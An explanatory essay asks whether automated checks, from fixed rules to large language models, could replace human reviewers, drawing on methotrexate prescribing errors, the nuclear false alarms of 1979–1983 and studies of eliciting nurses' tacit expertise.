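# Can an Automated Check Replace a Human Reviewer in a Safety-Critical Decision?

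## What does a human reviewer do, and what could take the reviewer's place?

In many kinds of work where a mistake can kill or cause lasting damage, a human reviewer examines what a colleague or a machine has produced before anyone acts on it, and can approve, change or stop it. Pharmacists check prescriptions, radiologists check each other's mammogram readings, hospital physicists check radiotherapy plans, and programmers check each other's code. Software can now do a growing share of this checking, which raises the question of whether it could do all of it, and what would go wrong if it did.

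A decision chain is the series of steps, taken by people or machines, that leads from the first data to an action with serious consequences. The reviewer is the person or program in that chain that examines the output of an earlier step and has the power to stop, change or pass it. A machine check is any automated step that does a reviewer's job, from a one-line rule to a large AI model.

### One prescription

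Methotrexate is a cancer drug that doctors also prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, in low doses taken once a week. Because most tablets are taken daily, people can easily prescribe, enter or take methotrexate daily by mistake. The overdose can suppress the bone marrow, destroy the liver and kidneys, and kill the patient. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found that the error can occur at any step from prescribing the drug to taking it.

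In *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023) presented an invented case to pharmacists in Switzerland. A 32-year-old woman brings in a new prescription from her family doctor for 2.5 mg methotrexate tablets, with the dosage "2-0-0-0", meaning two tablets every morning. The doctor should have prescribed two tablets once a week, so if nobody notices the error, she will take seven times the right dose.

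The decision chain for Miss Koster's tablets is short and starts when her doctor writes the prescription. Someone then enters it into the pharmacy's computer and can introduce errors in doing so. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a workflow in which technicians retype the doctor's shorthand as plain directions for the patient. A pharmacist verifies the result, the pharmacy fills and labels the package, and Miss Koster takes the tablets at home.

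A catch is an error the reviewer detects before it does harm, as when the pharmacist spots the daily dose and phones the doctor before the patient takes any. If the pharmacist lets the error through, that is a miss. A false alarm is an objection when nothing is wrong, such as a call to a cancer specialist who did intend the daily doses.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which collects reports of medication errors, describes a case in which a pharmacy missed a prescribing error. The prescription said 20 mg daily instead of 20 mg weekly. The dispensing software raised a high-dose alert but let the pharmacist bypass it. The patient received 100 mg within a week and died about a week after falling ill. In another case, the prescription was right, but the pharmacy's label told the patient to take the dose every day. A pharmacist found the error three weeks later, while going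 over the medicine with the patient at a refill, but this was too late to prevent a long hospital stay.

Pharmacists look for other errors besides a wrong frequency. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 common types of prescription error, compiled from guidelines and regulations. Some, such as a missing signature, are visible on the page. Others depend on the patient's kidney function, allergies or other medicines. One type, prescribing a drug that suits the diagnosis when a better one exists for the patient, is a matter of judgement.

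Human reviewers miss some errors. In *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013) used seeded errors, which researchers plant to measure how often reviewers catch them. They put 40 into the records of invented patients and asked staff in 57 hospital pharmacies to treat those patients as real. The staff detected 59% of the errors.

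### Four ways to replace the pharmacist's catch

The simplest substitute is a fixed rule that runs on data the pharmacist already has, such as one that blocks any order for daily oral methotrexate. In its best practices for hospitals, ISMP (2024) recommends that the system refuse a daily order until someone verifies a cancer diagnosis. Geneva University Hospitals run a related rule in PharmaCheck, a program that screens patient records for 20 dangerous situations. The rule alerts a pharmacist when the nursing schedule holds two methotrexate doses less than seven days apart. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* (Skalafouris, Reny and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 20 rules produced 447 alerts over 132 days, 90 of which led a pharmacist to intervene. Such rules are cheap and aren't affected by fatigue, but in the Swiss survey by Brühwiler and colleagues, 65 of 68 community pharmacies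 had no alert for a daily methotrexate dose. The most common safeguard, in 76 of 83 pharmacies, was an instruction to staff to work very attentively.

A machine can also compare the prescription with a second sensor or record. Miss Koster wants a refill, so software could compare the new dose with her last one and stop if a weekly dose has become a daily one. At a later step, pharmacies already scan barcodes to match the package against the order. This has notably reduced errors, though *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that staff find ways around it. Newer systems identify the pills from an image, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* cites accuracies above 98% for recent ones. Neither check would help Miss Koster, because her tablets are correct and the mistake is in the instructions. A comparison can only reveal a disagreement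 between its two sources, so comparing the new dose with the last one would miss the mistake if both prescriptions contained it.

Another candidate is a learned model, which reads the whole case and judges whether the prescription makes sense for the patient, so nobody has to describe the error in advance. Liu, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), using 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, 62 of which an expert panel had judged inappropriate. The human reviewers were two pharmacists with one to two years' experience. The model was Qwen3-14B, a small one from 2025, with the relevant package inserts added to its input.

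| Reviewer | Caught, of 62 bad prescriptions | False alarms, of 151 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacists with the model's output | 61 | 5 |

When the pharmacists could see the model's output, they dismissed at least ten of its false alarms but missed one error it had caught. That is a strong result for a small model, but the test covered a narrow range of errors. In 51 of the 62 bad prescriptions, a drug did not fit the diagnosis, and none of the 62 had a dangerous interaction between drugs.

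*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a harder task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to find every problem in the full coded records of 277 British patients and propose what to do. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and 12 of the 71 who had none. It got everything right for only 130 of the 277, and even that count may be too high, because the clinician who marked the answers saw them before forming a view. Most of the failures were in handling context, and few came from gaps in drug knowledge. One woman was taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model called this a duplication and advised stopping one, but the doctor had combined the two strengths to reach a dose that no single tablet provides.

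Redesign removes the need to catch an error by making the error impossible. The clearest example is another cancer drug, vincristine, which belongs in a vein and destroys the nervous system if someone injects it into the spinal fluid. ISMP counts more than 130 such accidents worldwide, often after staff picked up the wrong syringe. It recommends supplying the drug in a small bag of fluid, which holds too much to inject into the spine, and it knows of no such accident with a bag. For methotrexate, the equivalent would be an ordering screen that offers no daily option outside cancer care. Most redesigns only make the error less likely. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised test in which an ordering screen built around the patient's condition reduced faulty orders from 34 in 120 to 8 in 120. Redesign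 also addresses only the specific error it targets, so the vincristine bag does not prevent a wrong dose.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose the pharmacist catches Miss Koster's overdose and someone proposes a machine check for the job. There are three things to ask about it:

- Would the machine have caught this error?
- Would it catch other errors of this kind?
- Would it catch errors that nobody has foreseen?

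The rule that blocks daily methotrexate orders stops Miss Koster's prescription, but it doesn't prevent two other errors that led patients to take the drug too often. In one, the doctor correctly wrote "weekly" and the pharmacy printed "daily", so the rule had no incorrect order to block. In the other, recorded in ISMP's files, patients were told to take 2.5 mg every 12 hours for three doses each week. They misread the instructions and carried on for days, and some died.

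Ahuja (2026) describes a small, unforeseen error in *The Checking Problem*, a study that scored AI tools on financial paperwork. One entry in the study's answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared to make no mistakes because it had made the same one as the key. Every automated check on the study's figures passed. Ahuja found the error after noticing that a result looked implausible, and now uses a program to derive the answers again from the documents where possible.

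### Why hindsight makes the test too easy

Usually, a person notices something odd, works out what happened and then writes a check for it, which looks obvious afterwards. Anyone who understands an error can write a rule to catch it if the necessary data exist, so in hindsight a machine could almost always have caught the error. But this is weak evidence that anyone would have installed the rule beforehand, and it doesn't account for the false alarms the rule would have raised on other days.

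In a second study from Geneva, *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, Skalafouris, Blanc and colleagues (2022) started with 909 possible drug problems that a panel of four experts had found in the records of 315 hospital patients. They turned as many as they could into rules. One rule raised an alert for a patient on an opioid who had no laxative and had passed no stools for a day. The researchers had to leave out 209 problems, which involved medicines that patients took at home and the hospital had not renewed, because the record did not hold home medicines in a usable form. The remaining 700 produced 366 rules.

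The team then ran the rules on the same patients whose problems the rules were based on. The rules found 540 of the 700 problems. They also raised 3,511 alerts that matched nothing the panel had found, or about 11 per patient. Some of those may have been real problems that the panel missed, since nobody checked. Still, staff who face that many alerts stop reading them. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Of the 366 rules, 290 came from a problem that occurred in a single patient. The team never tested the rules on new patients, so how well they would work on them is unknown.

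Ahuja measured how much of an AI tool's output a person must check to keep the remaining errors below 1%, and how much hindsight changes that share. When the cut-off for checking was chosen with knowledge of where the errors lay, the share was 40% for tools that stated how confident they were and 37.5% for tools that didn't. When the cut-off was chosen on half the cases and applied to the other half, the shares rose to 49% and 100%.

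### Catch rate and match rate

A machine's catch rate is the share of all errors that it catches. Its match rate is the share of the human's catches that it also makes:

match rate = errors that both caught ÷ errors that the human caught

An automated check can catch more errors than a human reviewer and still miss some that the reviewer would have caught. Suppose a pharmacy receives 20 faulty prescriptions in a month. The pharmacist catches 10 of them, and a machine catches 14, including 6 of the pharmacist's 10. The machine's match rate, the share of the pharmacist's catches that it also makes, is therefore 60%. If the machine replaces the pharmacist, the pharmacy gains 8 catches and loses 4. If the 8 are missing signatures and the 4 are methotrexate overdoses, the pharmacy becomes more dangerous even though its catch rate rises from 50% to 70%. If it used both reviewers, it would catch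 18.

In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the model caught every bad prescription, including all 34 that the pharmacists caught, for a match rate of 100%. The Geneva rules matched 540 of the panel's 909 findings, or 59%. Software can also miss errors that people still catch. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese centre that mixes intravenous drugs rechecked nearly 80,000 prescriptions that review software had already approved and found 494 improper ones, with faults as plain as a wrong dose or a wrong diluent. The group working under a new, pharmacist-led procedure found four times as many as the control group, which suggests that the value of a human reviewer depends heavily on how the work is organised.

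### Why people disagree

People who want to keep a human reviewer cite famous catches, such as the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983. Others reply that people miss most errors and that a better check would do more good. In pharmacy, the miss rate is high but below half, at 41% for staff in the Dutch test and 45% for the two junior pharmacists in China. Brühwiler and colleagues take the second view. They regard instructions to staff as a weak safeguard and want pharmacies to prioritize software barriers. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that human review may exist in name only if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to object.

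The two camps are largely answering different questions. A famous catch proves that a person can stop an error nobody had planned for, but it can't show how often that happens, because nobody counts the misses. Catch rates include misses, but only for errors that researchers knew to plant or experts knew to look for, so they reveal very little about unforeseen errors. For routine prescriptions, the case for better machine checks is the stronger of the two, since the errors are frequent and mostly familiar. A missile-warning post may face only one serious error in decades, so no catch rate exists for those errors.

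## Could another computer have caught the false missile warnings that officers caught?

Between November 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet warning computers falsely reported nuclear attacks at least five times, and each time officers recognised the report as false. The officers later explained why they had doubted the warnings, and most of their reasons are simple enough to write as rules, so it is possible to work out what a machine check would have done in each case. A reviewer can fail either by passing a false warning up the decision chain or by dismissing a real attack.

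### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's ring of ground radars could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, which gave its leaders up to 15 minutes to respond. To extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, it added satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine just after launch. The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), reported to a bunker south of Moscow, where the duty officer had to validate any warning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983.

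Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what probably happened in orbit. Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. The designers had them view the fields at a very shallow angle, across the edge of the earth, so that sunlight reflected from the ground or clouds would pass through a lot of air and lose most of its strength. That night Cosmos 1382 was on watch, almost 32,000 km up. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have hit the sun.

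There were probably high clouds over Malmstrom. Clouds usually scatter sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds would also have had little air above them to absorb the reflection. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but at that angle the reflected sunlight reached the satellite's infrared sensor as a flash that looked like missile exhaust.

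A siren sounded in the bunker and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The computer reported one missile, then more as other clouds began to reflect sunlight, until the count reached five.

Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the warning. Briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he did not think anyone would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that its makers had rushed it into service. Nothing confirmed the warning, since the ground radars showed nothing and poor weather ruled out a visual check. According to a case study by Chatham House, a research institute in London, Petrov grew more suspicious when the console gave the warning the highest possible reliability rating, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions.

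None of this made him sure. He told TIME in 2015 that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50, and that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. The evidence didn't settle the question, so he decided based on his view of the consequences. A computer that had reached the same estimate would have needed a rule for what to do at those odds, and someone would have had to choose that rule in advance.

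### Where the accounts of 1983 conflict

It isn't certain that the warning had to go through Petrov to reach the Soviet leadership. The journalist David Hoffman described a chain in which Petrov reported to his supervisors, they reported to the General Staff, and the General Staff consulted the Soviet leader. Eric Schlosser wrote that the General Staff had already been alerted and was waiting for Petrov's advice. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have forwarded the warnings automatically, since Petrov later recalled that the staff were calling him for more information. If they are right, Petrov was an adviser whom others could have overruled, and catching the false alarm prevented less than the popular story suggests. It is also unclear what a confirmed warning would have led to. Chatham House believes that Soviet forces planned to launch under attack and not on a warning alone.

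The accounts also disagree about whether other satellites supported the warning, which affects what a machine could have done. In the Chatham House version, Petrov checked the readings from other satellites and found that they matched the warning. Forden and colleagues describe a single satellite on duty at that point in the rotation. If other satellites did agree, a program that compared the warning with their readings would have confirmed the false attack.

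Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* lists among Petrov's reasons that the ground radars had detected nothing, but Physics Today notes that those radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. In the first few minutes, a real attack would also have left the radar screens empty, so an empty screen was evidence of a false alarm only once missiles should have cleared the horizon. The accounts don't establish whether Petrov had decided by then. A program could have handled this better than a frightened crew by calculating when the first warhead should appear on radar and marking the warning as unconfirmed until then.

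Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame a person to avoid admitting that the hardware was flawed.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the United States, warnings passed through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its computers combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and some radars also sent their data directly to all four posts.

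On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was woken by a call at three in the morning and heard that about 250 missiles were on their way. In another call, the number rose to 2,200. He believed the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a final call that the other warning systems had reported no launches. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without Carter aboard.

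The picture showed a simulated attack. NORAD was testing software on the same computers that ran the live warning system, and the test data had reached the live display. NORAD's investigators spent four months on the incident, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, then told the Air Force that they could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Before the incident, NORAD had requested money for a separate test computer but had not received it.

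The alarms of 1980 came from a chip that cost 46 cents. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When the chip failed, the equipment that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers they were sending.

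Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarms to the president in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated for the Senate, says that SAC's screen first showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and after that it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

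SAC phoned NORAD at the start, and NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of a launch. The senators found three observations behind the officers' disbelief:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were looking at different numbers.

Brown considered the missing sensor data decisive. The indicators for the sensors were on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly, according to Hart and Goldwater, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

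NORAD then wrote a machine check for the error that people had just caught. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, calls this check a "software trap", designed to recognise the same fault and stop the false data. NORAD also put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap failed to stop the false data, SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The officers at NORAD declared at once that they had no confidence in the display.

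Brown did not explain why the trap failed. Three days is very little time to write and test a program for a fault that nobody has located, and the fault produced different numbers at different places each time, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. The officers didn't need a pattern because they looked at the sensor indicators, which would have exposed any false number.

### The officers' reasons as rules

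Four of the reasons work as rules that each reject a warning under one condition. The table applies them to the five alarms and to two other incidents that led to threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, describes both incidents. In October 1979 a radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. Petrov never said how many missiles would have convinced him, so the table uses a cut-off of 100. Where the records don't state what every sensor or command post showed, the entry is inferred from the cause of the alarm.

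| Warning | Reject if under 100 missiles | Reject if raw sensor data show no missiles | Reject if only one kind of sensor reports it | Reject if command posts show different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979: falling rocket body | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| 9 November 1979: simulation, 250 then 2,200 missiles | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 15 March 1980: four real missiles, no attack | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
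| 28 May 1980: faulty chip, 2,020 missiles | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3 June 1980: faulty chip, 2, then 200, then 2,020 | Rejects 2, accepts the rest | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 6 June 1980: faulty chip, 2,000 at SAC | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 26 September 1983: sunlight, five missiles | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Not applicable |
| A real attack with five missiles | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts | Accepts after a delay | Accepts |
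| A real attack with thousands | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts after a delay | Accepts |

Petrov's best-known reason, that a real attack would involve more missiles, makes the weakest rule. It works for 1983, but it would have accepted the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 once the number of missiles displayed rose. A cut-off high enough to reject the 1979 simulation would also reject an attack by 2,200 missiles. The rule would also reject a real attack by a few missiles, whether a limited strike or an unauthorised launch. Petrov could rely on the number because he had a theory of how the United States would fight, and the rule is only as reliable as that theory.

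Comparing the display with the raw sensor data would have caught all four of the false alarms that began inside NORAD's computers. A program could do this by reading the direct sensor feeds and blocking any message they don't support, without any understanding of war or missiles. The comparison fails when the sensor itself has detected something, as in 1983, when the satellite received a real, bright flash. The two extra incidents are a fairer test than the others because nobody derived the rules from them, and the comparison accepts both warnings as real.

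Whether a program caught the error would depend on what it checked. Suppose the chip had failed on 15 March 1980, while four real missiles were in the air. A program that checked only whether the sensors had detected any missiles would have passed on a warning of 200. To catch the error, it would have to compare the number of missiles in the warning with the number detected, and allow for sensors detecting a launch at different moments. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about the officers. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, he thought a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have ended much worse.

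The rule requiring a second kind of sensor does best in the table. The United States had already built its system on this principle, called "dual phenomenology". A satellite detects the heat of a burning engine and a radar detects a solid object in flight, and few things other than a missile produce both signals. The rule fails only on the Soviet training launch, where the missiles were real and the mistake was about where they were headed. Further tracking would resolve that, but requiring more sensors to agree would not.

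The disagreement between command posts was a good clue in 1980, because the chip corrupted each post's message separately. It would not have helped in 1979, when every post received the same simulation. The officers' remaining clue was that the display followed no sensible sequence. A program could easily have used that clue to reject 220 missiles that had landed without an explosion, but it would not have helped with the 1979 simulation, which was designed to look like an attack.

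Two of Petrov's reasons don't make usable rules. "The system is new" applies to true warnings as much as to false ones, so a program that acted on it would ignore the satellites until they were no longer new. His suspicion of the reliability rating could become a rule that rejects any rating too high for the conditions, but a programmer who knew enough to write that rule could have fixed the rating instead. Chatham House accepts that programmers could have built the number of missiles into the warning system, but doubts whether they could have foreseen every other situation. They did not foresee the mirror-like clouds, for example. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues more generally that rule-based automation works well in predictable settings but often poorly in new ones.

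The table also shares a weakness with the Geneva drug rules, which researchers tested on the patients who had inspired them, because it covers only a handful of famous alarms. American command posts held 78 conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held 3,703 routine conferences in the same 18 months. Staff cleared nearly all of these without alarming anyone. A proposed replacement would have to clear them too, and a rule that does very well on seven incidents might have failed on many of the others.

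### Would another officer have made the catch?

A machine check should be compared with the officers who would ordinarily be on duty, and Petrov was not quite typical of them. He was covering for a sick colleague that night. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who knew him, thought he had not been trained, as officers usually were, to tick boxes and accept the computer's output. Chatham House suggests that some of his colleagues would have examined the data less critically.

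Other people in similar posts failed. Three weeks earlier, Soviet air defence controllers had lost track of an American surveillance plane and picked up a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. A fighter pilot followed it and reported flashing lights, but this raised no doubts on the ground. The pilot received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died. In Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system had the final say over each launch but shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

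Catching the American false warnings of 1980 depended much less on who was on duty than it did in Petrov's case. Several officers at different posts reached the same conclusion within minutes, from indicators they could all see. Their reasoning is therefore easier to automate than Petrov's, but a machine would also have added less, at least while the officers were paying attention.

### What it costs to wait

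The rule that does best in the table uses up warning time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to cross between the two countries. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the northern radars about 15, and the Soviet figures were similar, so a country that waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning loses around half of its time. Missiles from submarines allow far less. An American radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the coast, which may leave no time to wait for confirmation.

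Waiting also helps only if the second sensor still works. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors early in an attack. A rule that treats the absence of a radar report as proof that there is no attack would then dismiss a real one. The program has to distinguish a working radar that detects nothing from one that has stopped reporting.

The Americans eased the problem by requiring stronger evidence for some actions than for others. SAC started its bombers' engines on any indication of an attack, even when it knew the data were doubtful, because bombers on the ground are easy targets and crews can switch the engines off again. Much stronger evidence was needed to convene the conferences that could have led to a launch, and the highest of them, which would have included the president, never met. Hart and Goldwater defended the early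 alerts as prudent. But the alerts carried a risk that the Americans could not measure, since Soviet officers might have seen the bombers getting ready and responded in kind. When reporters raised this in 1980, a Pentagon official would not rule out a chain reaction and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one, and Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. The two senators asked whether the controllers, who had dealt so well with stray data, could have recognised a real attack that arrived at the same time.

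### What the two countries changed

The Soviet repair was, in effect, a second sensor. From the following year, a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic apparently watched the same missile fields as the Oko satellites from a very different angle. A cloud might reflect sunlight towards one viewpoint, but not both at once. Engineers also added hardware and software filters to remove such reflections. Checking a second satellite was faster than waiting for radar, but both satellites detected the same infrared light, so they could both fail in a way that a radar would not.

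The Americans made more changes, several of which amounted to redesign. They stopped sending line-checking messages in the format of an attack warning, so a faulty chip that corrupted those messages could no longer produce a false report of missiles. NORAD also built a separate $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks off the live computers. These two changes blocked the ways the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had arisen, and neither required a person or a computer to recognise a false attack.

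Other changes were ordinary machine checks. New programs traced each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input. NORAD added error-detecting codes, which let a receiver test whether a message has changed on the way, and alarms that sounded whenever an active warning left the building. Comparing input with output can reveal any fault that alters the message between those two points, whereas the trap of 3 June had to recognise one particular fault.

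NORAD also gave its staff more to do. A new display let them see what the other posts were receiving. GAO reported that the commander now released all outgoing warning messages, whereas the computer had previously sent data by itself. At SAC, the duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The Air Force's new rules required him to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions, although a program could have made that comparison. Budura records that SAC would hold off until it had either those data or a statement of confidence from NORAD.

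GAO's auditors thought the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable and that the repairs should keep them from happening again. They were less hopeful about alarms that begin with a real object in the sky, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In July 1980, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, but that those failures had not set off alerts.

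## Can the reviewer's reasoning be written down for a machine?

The officers who doubted the missile warnings could explain why, and most of their reasons fit into a one-line rule. Other expert reviewers can explain much less. A nurse in a newborn intensive care unit may report only that a baby doesn't look right, and be correct. To build a machine check that catches the same problem, someone must find out what the nurse reacted to or find a way to build it without knowing.

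### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. One of his examples, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was recognising a face. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but can't say how they do it. The simplest way to build a machine check is to ask the expert for the rule and type it in, but this doesn't work for tacit knowledge. There are other ways, such as learning from examples. Engineers trained software on labelled photographs, and it now recognises faces very well even though nobody has written down how people do it.

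A more awkward problem is that people readily give reasons that are wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. A program that followed these people's stated reasons couldn't choose between the stockings, because the pairs differed only in position.

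Nisbett and Wilson thought that people describe the causes of their judgements correctly mainly when the true cause is also a plausible one. A swollen belly is a plausible cause for alarm, so a nurse who says it caused hers is fairly believable, though she may be repeating what a textbook taught her. An expert's account of her own reasoning is a hypothesis that someone has to check against cases.

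### Asking about one incident at a time

Elicitation is structured interviewing to find out which signs an expert uses and how. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one form of it, the critical decision method, while studying fire commanders. They had found that experienced commanders seldom compare options. A commander recognises a fire as being of a familiar type, thinks of the usual response and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out. Someone who never weighed up alternatives has little to report when an interviewer asks for the rule, so the interviewer asks about a single real incident instead. Klein and MacGregor (1988) set out the steps in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*:

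1. The expert picks an incident, usually from the past three months, in which a less experienced colleague might have failed.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see, hear or find out at each moment.
4. The interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks what prompted each change in the expert's view of the situation.
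5. Wherever the expert could have acted differently, the interviewer asks about the other options and about what a novice would have done.

The later questions bring out details missing from the expert's first account. One commander had judged the heat of a fire from the colour of the smoke. Another had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after fire burned through its supports. An interviewer can also ask what information the expert wanted but didn't have, or what would have happened if the expert had done nothing.

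Klein and MacGregor admit that the signs behind fast decisions, often the catches most worth copying in a machine check, were particularly hard to obtain because the experts were barely conscious of them. They also report that experts were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished account. This isn't very reassuring, since the shoppers in the stockings experiment would presumably have approved an accurate account of their own mistaken reasons. In one project, a sponsor was considering an expert system, a program built from experts' rules, to do the work of data analysts. The sponsor abandoned the idea after reading case studies, drawn from the interviews, of how the analysts worked.

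### What the nurses had noticed

In *Critical decision method* (1993), Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported using the method with 17 nurses from newborn intensive care units, who had worked in nursing for an average of 13 years. The nurses described occasions when they had realised early that a baby was becoming seriously ill, for instance from sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection. At first they tended to leave out the signs they had noticed or describe them vaguely. Detailed questioning produced a list of 70 signs, including poor muscle tone, swelling, trouble with clotting and eyes that looked sick. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then searched the medical and nursing literature and found no mention of 25 of them.

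So the nurses could state much of what had seemed to be intuition when asked the right questions. But stories about sick babies can't establish whether the 25 new signs predict sepsis, because they don't show how often the same signs appear in babies who stay well. A machine check needs that rate, which determines the number of false alarms.

A sister study shows more of how interviews are turned into rules. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, studied necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones. Each nurse first recalled a baby in whom she had correctly suspected the disease and then, if she could, one in whom she had wrongly suspected it and one in whom she had missed it. Asking about failures was a good precaution,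 because every sign looks reliable when an expert describes only successes.

Militello divided the incidents into 117 points at which a nurse's view of the baby had changed, and recorded the signs and the level of concern at each. She sorted the signs into three groups. The early bowel signs include a growing belly, milk left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. The signs of infection include a change in colour or activity, an unstable temperature and more frequent pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart. A hard or discoloured belly and plainly visible blood are late signs. The nurses' usual responses then reduce to something very close to a program:

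| What the nurse finds | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs | Looks for more bowel signs and for signs of infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs, with signs of infection | Usually tells a doctor or the senior nurse, who may stop the baby's feeds |
| Any late bowel sign | Calls a doctor immediately |

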